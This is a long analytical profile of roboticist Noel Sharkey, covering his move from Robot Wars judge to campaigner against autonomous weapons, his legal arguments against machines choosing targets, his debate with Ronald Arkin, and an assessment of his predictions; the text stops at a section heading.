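# Noel Sharkey: from robotics research and Robot Wars to the campaign against killer robots

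## How a robotics researcher and Robot Wars judge became a campaigner

Noel Sharkey (born 1948) is an emeritus professor of artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics at the University of Sheffield in England. Most people in Britain who recognise his name know him as the head judge of *Robot Wars*, a BBC game show in which amateur engineers built machines to fight each other. Since 2007 he has also campaigned against autonomous weapons. He co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars that wants a treaty against them, and became one of the main spokespeople for the wider Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He has much less patience with the other well-known fear about AI, that machines will become far cleverer than people and take control, and worries instead about stupid machines with guns.

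An autonomous weapon, which campaigners call a "killer robot", is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decision. Sharkey gave almost exactly this definition to a House of Lords committee in June 2023 and credited the United States with the wording (UK Parliament, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). His main concern is whether people have delegated the decision to kill. He does not object to autonomous navigation alone, which many military machines have.

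With some armed robots, a human makes each decision to fire, which is called having a person in the loop. In 2002, for example, a Predator drone flew itself to a point above a car full of al-Qaida suspects, but pilots 7,000 miles away decided to launch the missiles. Sharkey used this example in a winter 2008 newsletter article, *The grim reality of robots at war*, and was fairly relaxed about it. He wrote that remote-controlled and semi-autonomous machines carry "only the same ethical responsibilities as a traditional air strike".

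Taken literally, the definition covers guns that have defended ships against missiles for decades, since nobody approves each shot. Sharkey told the Lords that he accepts such systems, which sense and react to incoming military objects, and he keeps them in a separate category. Richard Moyes, another campaigner at the same session, agreed that missile defences work in the way the definition describes, but said that people control them well enough. Sharkey called the loitering munition, which circles an area until it finds a target and then dives on it, a "cusp weapon". Some loitering munitions home in on radar, which might be on a hospital roof.

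### Research and television

Sharkey came to robotics from experimental psychology, in which he holds a doctorate. His ICRAC profile lists posts at Essex, Exeter, Sheffield, Yale and Stanford, and lecturing in departments ranging from engineering to philosophy. According to Aarhus University's short biography, *Noel Sharkey*, his early reputation rests on neural computing and genetic algorithms. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Genetic algorithms develop solutions to a problem by varying the better candidates and discarding the rest. He was the founding editor of *Connection Science*, a neural computing journal, and ran it for 22 years. Present-day AI grew out of neural network research, so his later warnings came from someone who had worked on the technology.

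*Robot Wars* began in 1998. In the BBC's *The legacy of TV's Robot Wars* in 2016, Sharkey called himself "a very reluctant judge" who feared for his standing as a professor, and he considered leaving after the first series. He said he stayed because children at his talks had started asking about motor types, gearing and torque after the programme went out.

Sharkey judged 16 series of *Robot Wars*, including the international ones. In an interview with cs4fn, a computing magazine for young readers, he described deliberating for up to 45 minutes while an audience of 2,000 waited, and said he thought the judges had made at least one terrible mistake in every series. He also said the show had given him a way to talk to the public about science and engineering. From 2004 to 2010 he held a media fellowship from EPSRC, the British research council for engineering, to do more of this public communication.

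That audience seems to have helped turn Sharkey's attention to weapons. He has said that his conversations with the public drifted towards the ethics of technology, that journalists began asking him about military robots, and that he started reading American military plans so he would have something to tell them.

### Dating the turn

Sharkey gave his fullest account with dates to David Schley of Times Higher Education, for *Danger, danger* (2009). He said he became aware of the threat in early 2007 and then spent six months reading through US Air Force plans. His first article on the subject appeared in the *Guardian* on 18 August 2007, which roughly fits that timeline. However, he gave this account from memory two years later, in August 2009, when by his own admission he was seeking press coverage.

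The *Guardian* article is better evidence, because it shows what he thought at the time. The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality* (2007), a digest posted two days later, summarises its main points. Sharkey was responding to the arrival of the first armed ground robots in Iraq. He wrote that "we are sleepwalking into a brave new world" in which robots decide whom to kill, and that these robots were "not bright enough to be called stupid". He feared an arms race. He proposed international legislation and a code of ethics for autonomous robots at war, which was less than the outright ban he later supported.

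Sharkey began working on robot ethics around 2006 and turned to weapons the following year. The 2006 date appears in the Aarhus biography and in Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Noel Sharkey*, a speaker's note from a German political foundation. Their wording is so similar that both probably go back to one text, very likely his own, so they should count as one source. The date does not contradict the 2009 account, since Schley reported that Sharkey's early interest in robot ethics concerned such things as machines that look after children, and that weapons displaced it.

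A mocking 2010 article on the technology news site The Register said he had been warning about war robots "for at least the past ten years", which would mean he started in 2000 or earlier. No dated piece of his from before 2007 supports this, and the article was not written with much care for such details.

The cs4fn interview carries no date but was online by December 2007. Asked which robotics research he found inspiring, Sharkey said that there were many exciting trends, including humanoid robots, swarm intelligence, companions and "military ...". This is only one word at the end of a list that trails off, and an engineer can find a trend exciting without welcoming it. But it does not sound like someone who has just spent half a year being horrified by Air Force documents. The most likely explanation is that he gave the interview before he read them. If so, it is a small piece of evidence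 that he really did change his mind about something, and the only evidence here that does not depend on his memory.

Sharkey was not the first to raise concerns about autonomous weapons, nor the only one doing so in 2007. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow discussed who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon does what would ordinarily count as a war crime. He described such weapons as already in production. Sharkey brought experience in building robots and was already known to the press.

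### The first reception

Sharkey's television fame both helped him and exposed him to ridicule. On 27 February 2008 he gave a keynote address at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. According to the advance notice, *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity* (2008), he would warn about the first steps towards a robot arms race and about robots replacing the suicide bomber. The Register responded with *AI prof*, whose full headline went on to announce that the robot terrorists were coming, "Aiee!" The article introduced Sharkey as a "media prof", mentioned his membership of the actors' union, and mocked his estimate that someone could put together a basic flying killer robot for £250. It ended by suggesting that journalists and media professors had got themselves into "a robot-headline feedback loop".

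The Register's jokes about Sharkey contain a fair point, because he did depend on headlines and supplied good lines for them. The most quoted was about a robot that shoots a little girl because she points her ice cream at it to share. The same article also quoted at some length from his web page, where he made the much duller claim that the thinking robot is a fairytale and the real prospect is "dumb automatic machines" working as carers, nurses, soldiers and police. That claim is closer to the opposite of a robot apocalypse, although The Register presented it as another prediction of one.

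Not everyone laughed at the speech. The next day, *I for one welcome our new robotic overlords* (2008), a post on The NESS's sceptics' blog, answered the claim that automated military robots threaten humanity with "I agree. Seriously." It said that the claim was not yet true and that a machine takeover was unlikely this century, but that such weapons might be a credible risk fairly soon. Sharkey evidently knew how he sounded, because that year he titled a journal article on the American plans *Cassandra or False Prophet of Doom* (2008). Its sober abstract said that more than 4,000 American ground robots were serving in Iraq, mostly for bomb disposal, and that every armed system still had a person in the loop, though he expected that to change.

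### What changed and what did not

In September 2009 *New Scientist* ran an interview with Sharkey under a headline about AI as a dangerous dream. Its introduction, which GlobalSpec's *Why AI is a Dangerous Dream* (2009) reposted, said that he "used to be a believer in artificial intelligence" and now thought it a dangerous myth. The dates don't really support the idea that losing this belief turned him against robots. In the cs4fn interview, which is from 2007 at the latest and may well be older, he was already saying that there is no evidence that minds work like computers, and that he could not see how an inorganic object would ever feel anything. Yet he was still cheerful about robotics and called the period a possible golden age. His doubt about machine minds seems to predate his encounter with the Air Force plans, which alarmed him because he did not think the software could do what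 the planners expected of it.

Sharkey had built robots, often biologically inspired ones, and shown them in museums. After 2007 he mostly wrote about what other people's robots should and shouldn't do. The publications on his ICRAC profile are about surgery, care of the elderly and military drones, and he took up a Leverhulme fellowship to assess robots on the battlefield.

Sharkey opposed autonomous weapons but still supported other uses of robots, including military ones. In 2009 he recommended robots to Times Higher Education for cleaning, harvesting crops and disarming bombs, and said of AI, after 30 years in the field, "I love it". In *Robotics Prof issues warning on military bots*, a report on a London briefing that August, Hartley noted that Sharkey claimed to be neither a pacifist nor an anti-war campaigner. Sharkey told Scientific American that it was quite realistic to let driverless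 military lorries carry supplies unsupervised. According to the magazine, he proposed a global ban on autonomous weapons "until they can comply" with the rules of war, a condition later dropped from the demands he put his name to.

*Robot Wars* returned to the BBC in July 2016 after 13 years, with Sharkey again on the judging panel. By then he also belonged to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 60 organisations, while the show's past contestants included a robot called Killertron. In the BBC article, he explained that people control the show's robots by radio, competing against each other under a good deal of stress. He called it a sport and a game show about the humans behind the machines. To illustrate the spirit of the contest, he described how an Australian team's robot was left in pieces by an airport search, and rivals lent the team their own best machine.

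The defence works on his own terms, because he objects to weapons that act without a human decision, and on *Robot Wars* a person always decides. In the same article he argued at some length that steered machines are real robots, citing the inventor Nikola Tesla's radio-controlled boats of 1898. He therefore distinguishes between robots by who makes the decision and against whom.

Sharkey wants autonomous weapons banned, but robots under human control have also troubled him. A few weeks before Robot Wars returned, police in Dallas used a radio-controlled robot to carry explosives into a building and kill a man suspected of shooting 12 officers. Sharkey found this disquieting even though a person controlled the robot throughout, and he mentioned the growing use of robots in policing and border control.

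### A committee, then a coalition

ICRAC's founding documents have the same breadth. Four men, of whom only Sharkey was a roboticist, met in Sheffield in early September 2009. TMCnet's *New Group Aims to Curb Military Use of Robots* (2009), a trade report based on one in *New Scientist*, names Sharkey alongside the physicist Jürgen Altmann of Dortmund, the philosopher Peter Asaro, and Sparrow of Monash University near Melbourne, who wrote the 2007 paper.

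Their declaration, ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), called on states to begin urgent talks about arms control for military robots. The founders proposed discussing a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". They also wanted states to consider limits on the range and weapons of drones with a person in the loop, a ban on putting nuclear weapons on any unmanned system, a ban on robot weapons in space, and the danger that military robots would make wars easier to start.

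The item on drones is slightly at odds with Sharkey's view the year before that a remotely piloted strike raised no more questions than an ordinary one. He may have changed his mind, or the item may have been a compromise among four people from different disciplines. A year later he signed a stronger version, which a majority of participants backed at a workshop in Berlin in October 2010. It called for limits on the payload, endurance and numbers of remotely operated armed vehicles, and a ban on autonomous ones. Twenty-one people endorsed the statement by name, and the text records that others disagreed about the details and the ethics.

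The Register also covered the Berlin meeting, in *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots* (2010). Its writer called Sharkey a "media-Cassandra" and said that "nobody serious" had paid him any attention. This was rude, but perhaps not far off as a description of ICRAC's influence in 2010, when a few dozen academics had mostly agreed on a text.

The issue gained attention when disarmament professionals joined in. On 19 October 2012 representatives of seven non-governmental organisations met in New York and set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which they launched in London on 23 April 2013. According to the launch announcement, Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), the coordinator was Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, which had helped to bring about the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions.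 ICRAC had one of nine seats on the steering committee. Its chair, Sharkey, was one of five principal spokespeople, along with Jody Williams, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work to ban landmines.

Sharkey's role in the announcement was to explain the technology. Williams spoke of a moral line that machines must not cross. Sharkey said that the weapons are computer-directed systems, not "self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots", and that opponents could hack, jam, spoof or otherwise fool them. He argued that using them against an adaptive enemy would be "a grave military error", an objection that even an officer with no interest in disarmament could accept.

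Experienced campaigners built and ran the Campaign, so calling Sharkey its founder would overstate his role, though ICRAC was a founding member, as he told the Lords in 2023. The campaigners also narrowed the demand. ICRAC had asked for limits on piloted drones as well, but the Campaign's central call was only for a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons.

ICRAC's position changed in the same way after states began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva. In May 2014 Sharkey announced, in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, that the group had achieved the first part of its purpose because the discussion it had asked for was under way. By July it had a new mission, set out in *ICRAC's new mission statement* (Sauer, 2014): a legally binding treaty to prohibit the development, testing, production and use of autonomous weapons "in all circumstances",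 with no exception for machines that might one day be able to comply.

Asaro now chairs ICRAC, and Sharkey is its emeritus chair. When Sharkey introduced himself to the Lords in 2023, he mentioned the Campaign's decade of work at the United Nations and called it "very depressing, I must say". There was still no treaty in November 2026, as Overton (2026) wrote in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare*.

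## His argument that machines cannot lawfully choose whom to kill

In the year the Campaign formed, Sharkey (2012) set out his legal case for a ban in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, published in the *International Review of the Red Cross*. He argued that robots cannot comply with two rules in the laws of war. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and from the wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. He added that when a robot breaks either rule, it is unclear who is accountable.

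### Distinction

Sharkey accepted that machines can discriminate in some sense. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, picks up a radar signal, checks it against a database and dives on the radar if the signal isn't friendly. He called this a weak form of discrimination, because the radar might be on the roof of a school.

He thought a robot could do better only with much better senses. Cameras, infrared, sonar and lasers may show that something is a human being, but not much more. Laboratory systems could recognise still faces, but he doubted they would cope with moving people in the confusion of battle when British teenagers could beat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

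The robot would also need a definition of a civilian. A computer can carry out any procedure that someone can write down in enough detail, and Sharkey compared such a procedure to a knitting pattern. Nobody has defined a civilian in that much detail. The 1949 Geneva Convention leaves the definition to common sense, and the 1977 Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant.

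Sharkey argued that even a machine that could reliably tell a uniform from ordinary clothes would lack common sense and battlefield awareness. He suspected that matching humans in these abilities might be computationally intractable, meaning that no practical amount of computing would achieve it. In a footnote, he allowed that some unforeseen event could change his mind.

Sharkey's argument about definitions has weakened the most, because programs now learn categories from labelled examples and nobody has to write the definition down. By the time he gave evidence to the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023), he was objecting to the examples instead. Learning can take millions of attempts, which rules out training on a real battlefield, and he did not know where else the examples would come from. The new situations a chess program meets are still games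 of chess, whereas people in war keep doing things that nobody thought to put in the training data. Richard Moyes added that whether a person is a lawful target depends on context, and that even carrying a gun does not settle it. The old problem therefore partly remains, because someone has to label the examples, and "lawful target" is a much harder label to apply than "man with a rifle".

Sharkey illustrated this with a story about US marines in Afghanistan who caught insurgents in an alleyway and were about to shoot when they noticed the men were carrying a coffin. The marines lowered their guns, took off their helmets and let them pass. Sharkey said that an autonomous weapon would probably have killed them all, and that if you trained it to spare people carrying coffins, every insurgent would carry one. His second point is the better argument, since an enemy can exploit any fixed rule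 once he works it out. The marines' decision looks more like mercy than distinction, because the laws of war do not generally protect fighters for attending a funeral.

### Proportionality and accountability

Sharkey divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to minimize collateral damage by choosing the right munition and directing it well. Machines can help with this, and the US military already had software for it, called bugsplat. He imagined a strike near a school with 200 children, where good software might limit the deaths to 50 children when a different bomb would have killed them all.

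The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all. Someone has to weigh the deaths of those fifty children against what the attack would gain, which may be nothing if it turns the local population against the attackers. Using software to cut the deaths from 200 to fifty does not establish that fifty is acceptable. Sharkey called the decision qualitative and subjective, and wanted to leave it to experienced commanders who would have to answer for it.

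A robot cannot be held accountable for what it does, and Sharkey thought it would be hard to decide who should be. The fault might lie with the commander who sent it, who is the obvious candidate, or with whoever programmed the mission, the manufacturer, or the senior staff and policymakers who decided to deploy it. And someone could always claim that the robot had been damaged or tampered with.

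### A robot with a guilt variable

Sharkey spent much of the 2012 paper on the work of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin had designed software, with US Army funding, to keep an armed robot within the laws of war. Its best-known part is the "ethical governor". In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan describe the governor as holding a set of coded constraints on lethal action. When it intervenes, it notifies the robot's planning software, which can look for another plan, and alerts the operator to the possible infraction.

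Sharkey objected that the governor had no sensors of its own and depended entirely on information from systems that nobody had yet built. By itself it could not distinguish between "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank". He also complained that Arkin discussed distinction and proportionality without doing research on either. Arkin would have disputed some of this, but in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) he called his own work "baby-steps" and said that he had tested the prototype only in simulation.

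"Guilt" belongs to another component, which Arkin called the ethical adaptor in *Moral Emotions for Robots*. It changes the robot's behaviour after unexpectedly high battle damage, to make a repeat less likely. According to Sharkey, the guilt is a single number that rises each time the system, relying on human input, registers an ethical violation. Once the number passes a fixed maximum, the weapon will not fire.

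As an invented example, suppose the maximum is 5. The robot damages a clinic, and an operator enters a violation worth 2. It then kills a farmer, and the operator enters a violation worth 3. The robot can still fire because the total, now 5, has not passed the maximum. Then it hits a house, a violation worth 1, which brings the total to 6 and shuts off the weapon. If nobody had found out about the farmer, the total would be 3 and the robot could still fire.

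The number rises only after the harm, and Arkin admits that this is a weakness, according to *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?*, an article from the technology ethics institute IEET. The governor doesn't share this weakness, since it is meant to stop an unlawful shot before the robot takes it.

Sharkey compared the guilt function to a thermostat. In his example, an unscrupulous care home owner saves money by turning down the heating, and elderly residents get hypothermia. The law forces the owner to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical, or accuse it of behaving unethically if someone changed the setting. People made the moral decision, and the device carries it out. Arkin had also written that a robot exhibits compassion by strictly following the laws of war. Sharkey replied that his refrigerator must then be compassionate,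 because it had never stopped his children from taking food.

Sharkey borrowed this criticism from Drew McDermott, an AI professor at Yale. McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs names, such as "UNDERSTAND", that described what they hoped the code would do. He called such a name a "wishful mnemonic" and suggested renaming the routine "G0034" to see whether anyone still believed that it understood. Sharkey thought "weapons disabler" would have been a fairer name for what Arkin called "guilt". He worried that politicians and generals would trust an armed robot because they had heard that it had a conscience.

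This is good criticism of Arkin's vocabulary, and the plainer name makes it much easier to see how little the mechanism does. But a weapons disabler that reliably stopped a malfunctioning robot would be worth having whatever Arkin called it, and the criticism does not show whether his robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

### The case for letting machines try

Arkin starts from the fact that armies have slaughtered civilians throughout history, and he cites a US Surgeon General's report on troops in Iraq as evidence that the problem persists. He asks only that robots break the laws of war less often than people do, not that they be perfectly ethical. He thinks this is achievable, though "not soon and not easily".

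Arkin argues that a robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it hasn't clearly identified a target. He says it can also carry better sensors than human eyes, combine information from more sources, and operate without fear or anger. It may also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress bend new information to fit what they already believe. Arkin thinks this contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He adds that a robot working alongside soldiers could report their crimes, and that its presence alone might prevent some.

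Arkin (2015) argued in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, that if such machines are possible, a ban would lead to more civilian deaths. He proposed strict limits on their use. The robots would do specialised jobs in wars between states, not in counterinsurgencies, and would work beside soldiers, with a human able to override them. His examples were guarding a perimeter in the Korean demilitarised zone, countering snipers and clearing rooms. Clearing rooms fits poorly with his aim of avoiding civilians, since they may be inside.

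Arkin supported a moratorium while researchers found out whether the idea works. He wrote in *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (2020) that if the technology cannot reduce collateral damage, "then indeed it should be banned". This is surprisingly close to Sharkey's position in 2009, when he wanted a ban until robots could comply with the rules of war.

By 2012 Sharkey was replying that soldiers' misconduct is no evidence that robots would behave better, and that armies should spend the money on ethical training and closer monitoring. He was right about the evidence, but Arkin's claim is conditional, and better training for soldiers does not refute it.

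Arkin has since been trying to measure what he used to predict. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2025 paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, with co-authors from Penn State and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, was funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In its example, a drone finds an enemy convoy in a zone where it has permission to attack, but near a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The paper proposes simulating many variants of the mission and scoring how ethically difficult it is, what the weapon can do, and how it behaves. A score of 0 means the use is illegal, 1 means the legal minimum as a military lawyer defines it, and higher numbers mean improvements on that. Optional letters give credit for going beyond the law, such as by deliberately reducing civilian casualties. Arkin's publication list, Georgia Tech's *Ronald Craig Arkin*, includes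 an April 2026 conference paper on measuring ethical difficulty.

This improves on a guilt variable because other people can check the scores. But Sharkey had already told the Lords that you can test an autonomous weapon in simulation as much as you want and still not know what it will do on a battlefield, particularly when it meets other military systems. The 2025 paper also still relies on wishful mnemonics, since all its evidence is arranged to support the claim that the weapon "acts Ethically".

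*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article by a legal scholar, offers the strongest recent reply on distinction. It argues that the rule governs how armies use weapons and seldom makes a weapon itself unlawful. When uniformed armies fight each other, many targets are tanks, aircraft and ammunition depots, which a machine can recognise fairly easily. If an anti-tank weapon may mistake a bulldozer for a tank, using it near a building site could be unlawful, but the weapon itself would remain lawful. Nor does a machine have to read minds to recognise surrender, because the law protects a combatant who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender". Some existing machines can already detect signals such as raised hands and white flags. Pilots and artillery crews often can't identify the wounded either, and the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available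 to them.

This refutes Sharkey's claim in its most general form. It is much weaker when applied to insurgency, the case that worried him most, because insurgents dress like civilians. The article treats such wars separately for that reason.

The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman challenged the accountability argument in a paper that Sharkey quotes. They wrote that putting people on trial afterwards is "just one of many mechanisms" for getting armies to obey the laws of war, and that campaigners who insist on having an individual to prosecute may block machines that would have reduced harm to civilians. This is a serious objection, since preventing harm to civilians helps them more than prosecuting someone afterwards. Sharkey replied that using a weapon without a clear chain of accountability "is not a moral option", and that without enforcement many more civilians could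 die. That prediction might be right, but he gave no evidence for it.

A newer reply is that machines could make it easier to find out who was at fault. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) points out that human decisions under fire have always been opaque, whereas a computer can record what information it had and which options it rejected. But the paper also argues, and Sharkey would hardly disagree, that the real ethical problem is machines that behave unpredictably, because commanders are legally expected to foresee the effects of their weapons.

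### If the machines became excellent

Sharkey's points about sensors and common sense depend on the limits of technology. His point about coding a definition does too, because it depends on a style of programming that has since gone out of fashion. None of these points would hold if machines were much better, as he more or less concedes in a footnote.

Sharkey's argument from hard proportionality is stronger. Even if a machine could predict exactly how many people a strike would kill and how the neighbours would react, someone would still have to decide how many deaths the target is worth. But a commander could make that decision in advance, set limits on the area, time and permitted harm, and then send the machine. Whether this is good enough depends on how much can change between the order and the attack, so the question becomes how long and over how wide an area a weapon may operate.

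Better engineering doesn't solve the accountability problem, since even an excellent machine will sometimes kill the wrong person and can't stand trial for it. But the problem can be solved. Arkin agrees that a human must always bear responsibility, and states could write a rule that makes the commander responsible. Sharkey thought this would be unfair if the fault lay elsewhere. The rule would be fairer if commanders had enough control over the weapon to know what they were taking responsibility for.

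Robert Sparrow, who co-founded ICRAC with Sharkey, has looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that would hold even if they worked well. In his 2016 paper *Robots and respect*, he argued that the case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but that there would still be something wrong with such targeting. Sharkey's 2012 paper contains only traces of this kind of argument. He calls autonomous weapons a further dehumanisation of war and says in a footnote that he has other objections but no space for them.

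He needed those other objections to justify the policy he later supported, ICRAC's 2014 demand for a ban "in all circumstances". If robots can't yet tell civilians from combatants, that is a reason to ban them only until they can. A ban in all circumstances requires objections that would still apply however well the machines performed.

### What he would prohibit and allow

In April 2018 Sharkey gave states at the UN talks in Geneva a short guide to "meaningful human control", the standard many campaigners want in law. It means, roughly, that a person understands the target and the situation well enough to answer for the attack. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted a scale from research on how people supervise machines:

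| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human has time and attention to deliberate |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
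| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable |

Sharkey rejects level 3, even though a person approves every attack, because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion and stop looking for evidence against it. He cites an experiment by the researcher M. L. Cummings with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate.

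Sharkey, who trained as a psychologist, explains this by the difference between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. Automatic thinking suppresses doubt and ignores missing evidence. For example, a man firing a rifle looks like a hostile target until someone looks around and sees the wolf after his goats. This kind of error closely resembles the scenario fulfilment that Arkin blames for the *Vincennes* incident. Arkin concludes that people are the weak point and that machines should take over some of their decisions, whereas Sharkey wants to give people more time to deliberate.

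Sharkey considers a short period in which to veto an attack even worse, because the attack goes ahead unless someone objects. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed something close to this in 2026. Its *Hands on the Trigger* asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence, so that operators do not approve attacks without thinking. The group shares Sharkey's worry, but five seconds leaves little time to deliberate.

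Sharkey considers human control meaningful only if a commander or operator is fully aware of the target area when starting an attack and can notice if anything changes. They must also take an active part in the attack, have time to consider whether it is necessary and whom else it might harm, and be able to call it off quickly. Taken literally, these conditions would rule out much of ordinary warfare. An artillery crew firing at a distant grid reference is rarely fully aware of what is there, and cannot stop a shell once it has been fired.

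He also presented a shorter version to the meeting on ICRAC's behalf. In that statement, ICRAC (2018) distinguished control by use, which covers what the operator must do, from control by design, which requires that the weapon be unable to work without meaningful human control. A weapon that nobody can control well enough to obey the law would be illegal in itself. Sharkey remarked, "on a pedantic note", that an autonomous weapon under meaningful human control would no longer be autonomous.

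The 2018 guidelines make no exception for the missile defences that Sharkey later accepted before the Lords. He called them SARMO weapons, short for "sense and react to military objects", and gave the Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome as examples, though he said such systems have sometimes gone wrong. He does not accept weapons that are given the decision to kill.

His most useful example was MANTIS, a German system that shoots down mortar shells in flight. Sharkey had no objection to that, but he had read in the manufacturer's small print that the system could also work out where a shell came from. If it then fired at that location automatically, without anyone checking whether the location was in the middle of a village, he would count it as an autonomous weapon. He considered radar-seeking munitions a borderline case for a similar reason.

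Other campaigners draw the line in slightly different places. Moyes would ban autonomous systems that target people and any that their users cannot adequately control, and would limit how long and over how large an area the rest may operate. In the Jacobin interview *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Sparrow says that a modern anti-tank mine also chooses its target in a sense, since it can tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle, but he finds it hard to get too worried about that.

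Sharkey's line is difficult to apply in practice. MANTIS can fall on either side of it depending on whether it fires at a shell or at the people who launched the shell, so a treaty would have to regulate how armies use such a system as well as which systems they may own. Weapons that react to military objects can also endanger people. The 2018 guidelines cite the American Patriot air defence system as an example of what goes wrong when operators have only a moment to veto. It shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen.

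## His predictions about robot weapons and what has happened since

Between 2007 and 2012, Sharkey made four predictions about robot weapons that are specific enough to check. He gave a number of years for only one of them and gave no probabilities, so judging their accuracy depends partly on how one interprets words like "soon".

Sharkey's one prediction with a number comes from reporters' paraphrases. In *Call for debate on killer robots*, Palmer (2009) reported for BBC News that Sharkey thought technology that could reliably tell friend from foe was at least 50 years away. Hartley's report left out "reliably", which makes the claim much bolder. The rest of Hartley's report is so close to the BBC's that it hardly counts as separate evidence.

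| Date | Prediction | What would count as right or wrong | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, repeated in 2008 | A robot arms race that will be "difficult to stop" | Right if major powers compete to field such weapons and attempts at restraint fail; wrong if the competition fades or a treaty contains it | Largely right |
| February 2008 | Robots may before long become a standard terrorist weapon and replace the suicide bomber | Right if armed groups routinely use robots instead of bombers; wrong if suicide bombing carries on regardless | Right about cheap drones, wrong about replacement |
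| August 2009 | Reliable telling of friend from foe is at least 50 years away | Wrong if machines match soldiers at it before 2059; nobody can show it to be right until then | Open, though he badly underestimated object recognition |
| 2012 | The person in the loop is "set to change soon" | Right if armies began routinely using weapons that choose their own targets within a few years; wrong if people still choose nearly all targets | Wrong about the timing, right about the direction |

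### The arms race and the terrorists

Sharkey based his arms race forecast largely on American military plans, which turned out to be unreliable. In his winter 2008 article, he cited the US$230 billion Future Combat Systems project and Congress's wish for a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. Robert Gates, the US defence secretary, cancelled the project's vehicles in 2009 and the army wound it up. By 2015, far less than a third of the army's ground combat vehicles were unmanned. Sharkey had also described the project as an effort to develop unmanned vehicles, although it centred on crewed ones. The X-47B, an experimental jet that he mentioned to the Lords in 2023, landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013 but never entered service.

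The arms race happened anyway, mostly with small, cheap drones. Sharkey had expected one because of falling prices and easier technology, and Russia and Ukraine now build drones by the million. It is less clear how much they are competing on autonomy, since people still fly most of the drones.

Sharkey also based his forecast about terrorists on prices. According to *Killer military robots pose latest threat to humanity*, he said that making autonomous robot weapons "wouldn't require a lot of skill", because amateurs could buy the components ready-made. He was right about the components. Islamic State dropped grenades from hobby drones around Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and other armed groups have copied the idea. But they use drones alongside their other weapons. They have not given up suicide bombing, and a suicide bomber attacked a church in Damascus in June 2025.

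Most of these drones aren't autonomous weapons either. Someone steers them or sends them to coordinates chosen in advance. The £250 GPS-guided drone in Sharkey's example would have navigated to preset coordinates by itself, but a person would still have selected the target.

### Recognising a tank and judging a person

Telling "friend from foe" can mean recognising an object, such as telling a tank from a tractor or one army's tank from another's. It can also mean judging whether a person may lawfully be attacked, which requires working out whether a man with a rifle is a soldier, a goatherd or someone trying to surrender. Sharkey meant the judgement about people, so a machine that recognises tanks doesn't refute him. He told the BBC that robots can't discriminate between civilians and non-civilians, and that "it's hard enough for soldiers to do that".

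Sharkey was too pessimistic, though, about how soon computers would recognise objects. Scientific American, reporting his case for a ban, gave picking a cow out of a barnyard scene as an example of something computers could not do. In summer 2012 Sharkey wrote that machines might move towards some limited visual discrimination, in narrowly constrained circumstances, "within the next fifty years". That autumn a neural network won the main image recognition contest by a wide margin, and about a decade later cheap drones were carrying software that could follow a vehicle. This was within his fifty years, but his wording suggests he did not expect it by 2022.

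He was more careful about human-level discrimination, which he suspected might be computationally intractable. If so, machines will never achieve it, and "at least 50 years" was an understatement. He said an unforeseen event could change his mind, but he hasn't treated the large improvement in image recognition as such an event. In 2023 he told the Lords that machine learning is "statistical pattern recognition" and cannot guarantee compliance with the laws of war.

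A fair test would show machines and soldiers the same scenes from an insurgency and compare their mistakes. The human standard may not be very high. In 2009 Sharkey estimated that 60 drone attacks in Pakistan over about three years had killed 14 al-Qaeda members and 687 civilians. A person had decided to fire each time. Other counts put the civilian share much lower, though even that may not be hard for a machine to match. But Sharkey blamed the intelligence behind the attacks, and a machine using the same intelligence would attack the same targets.

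### Who chooses the target now

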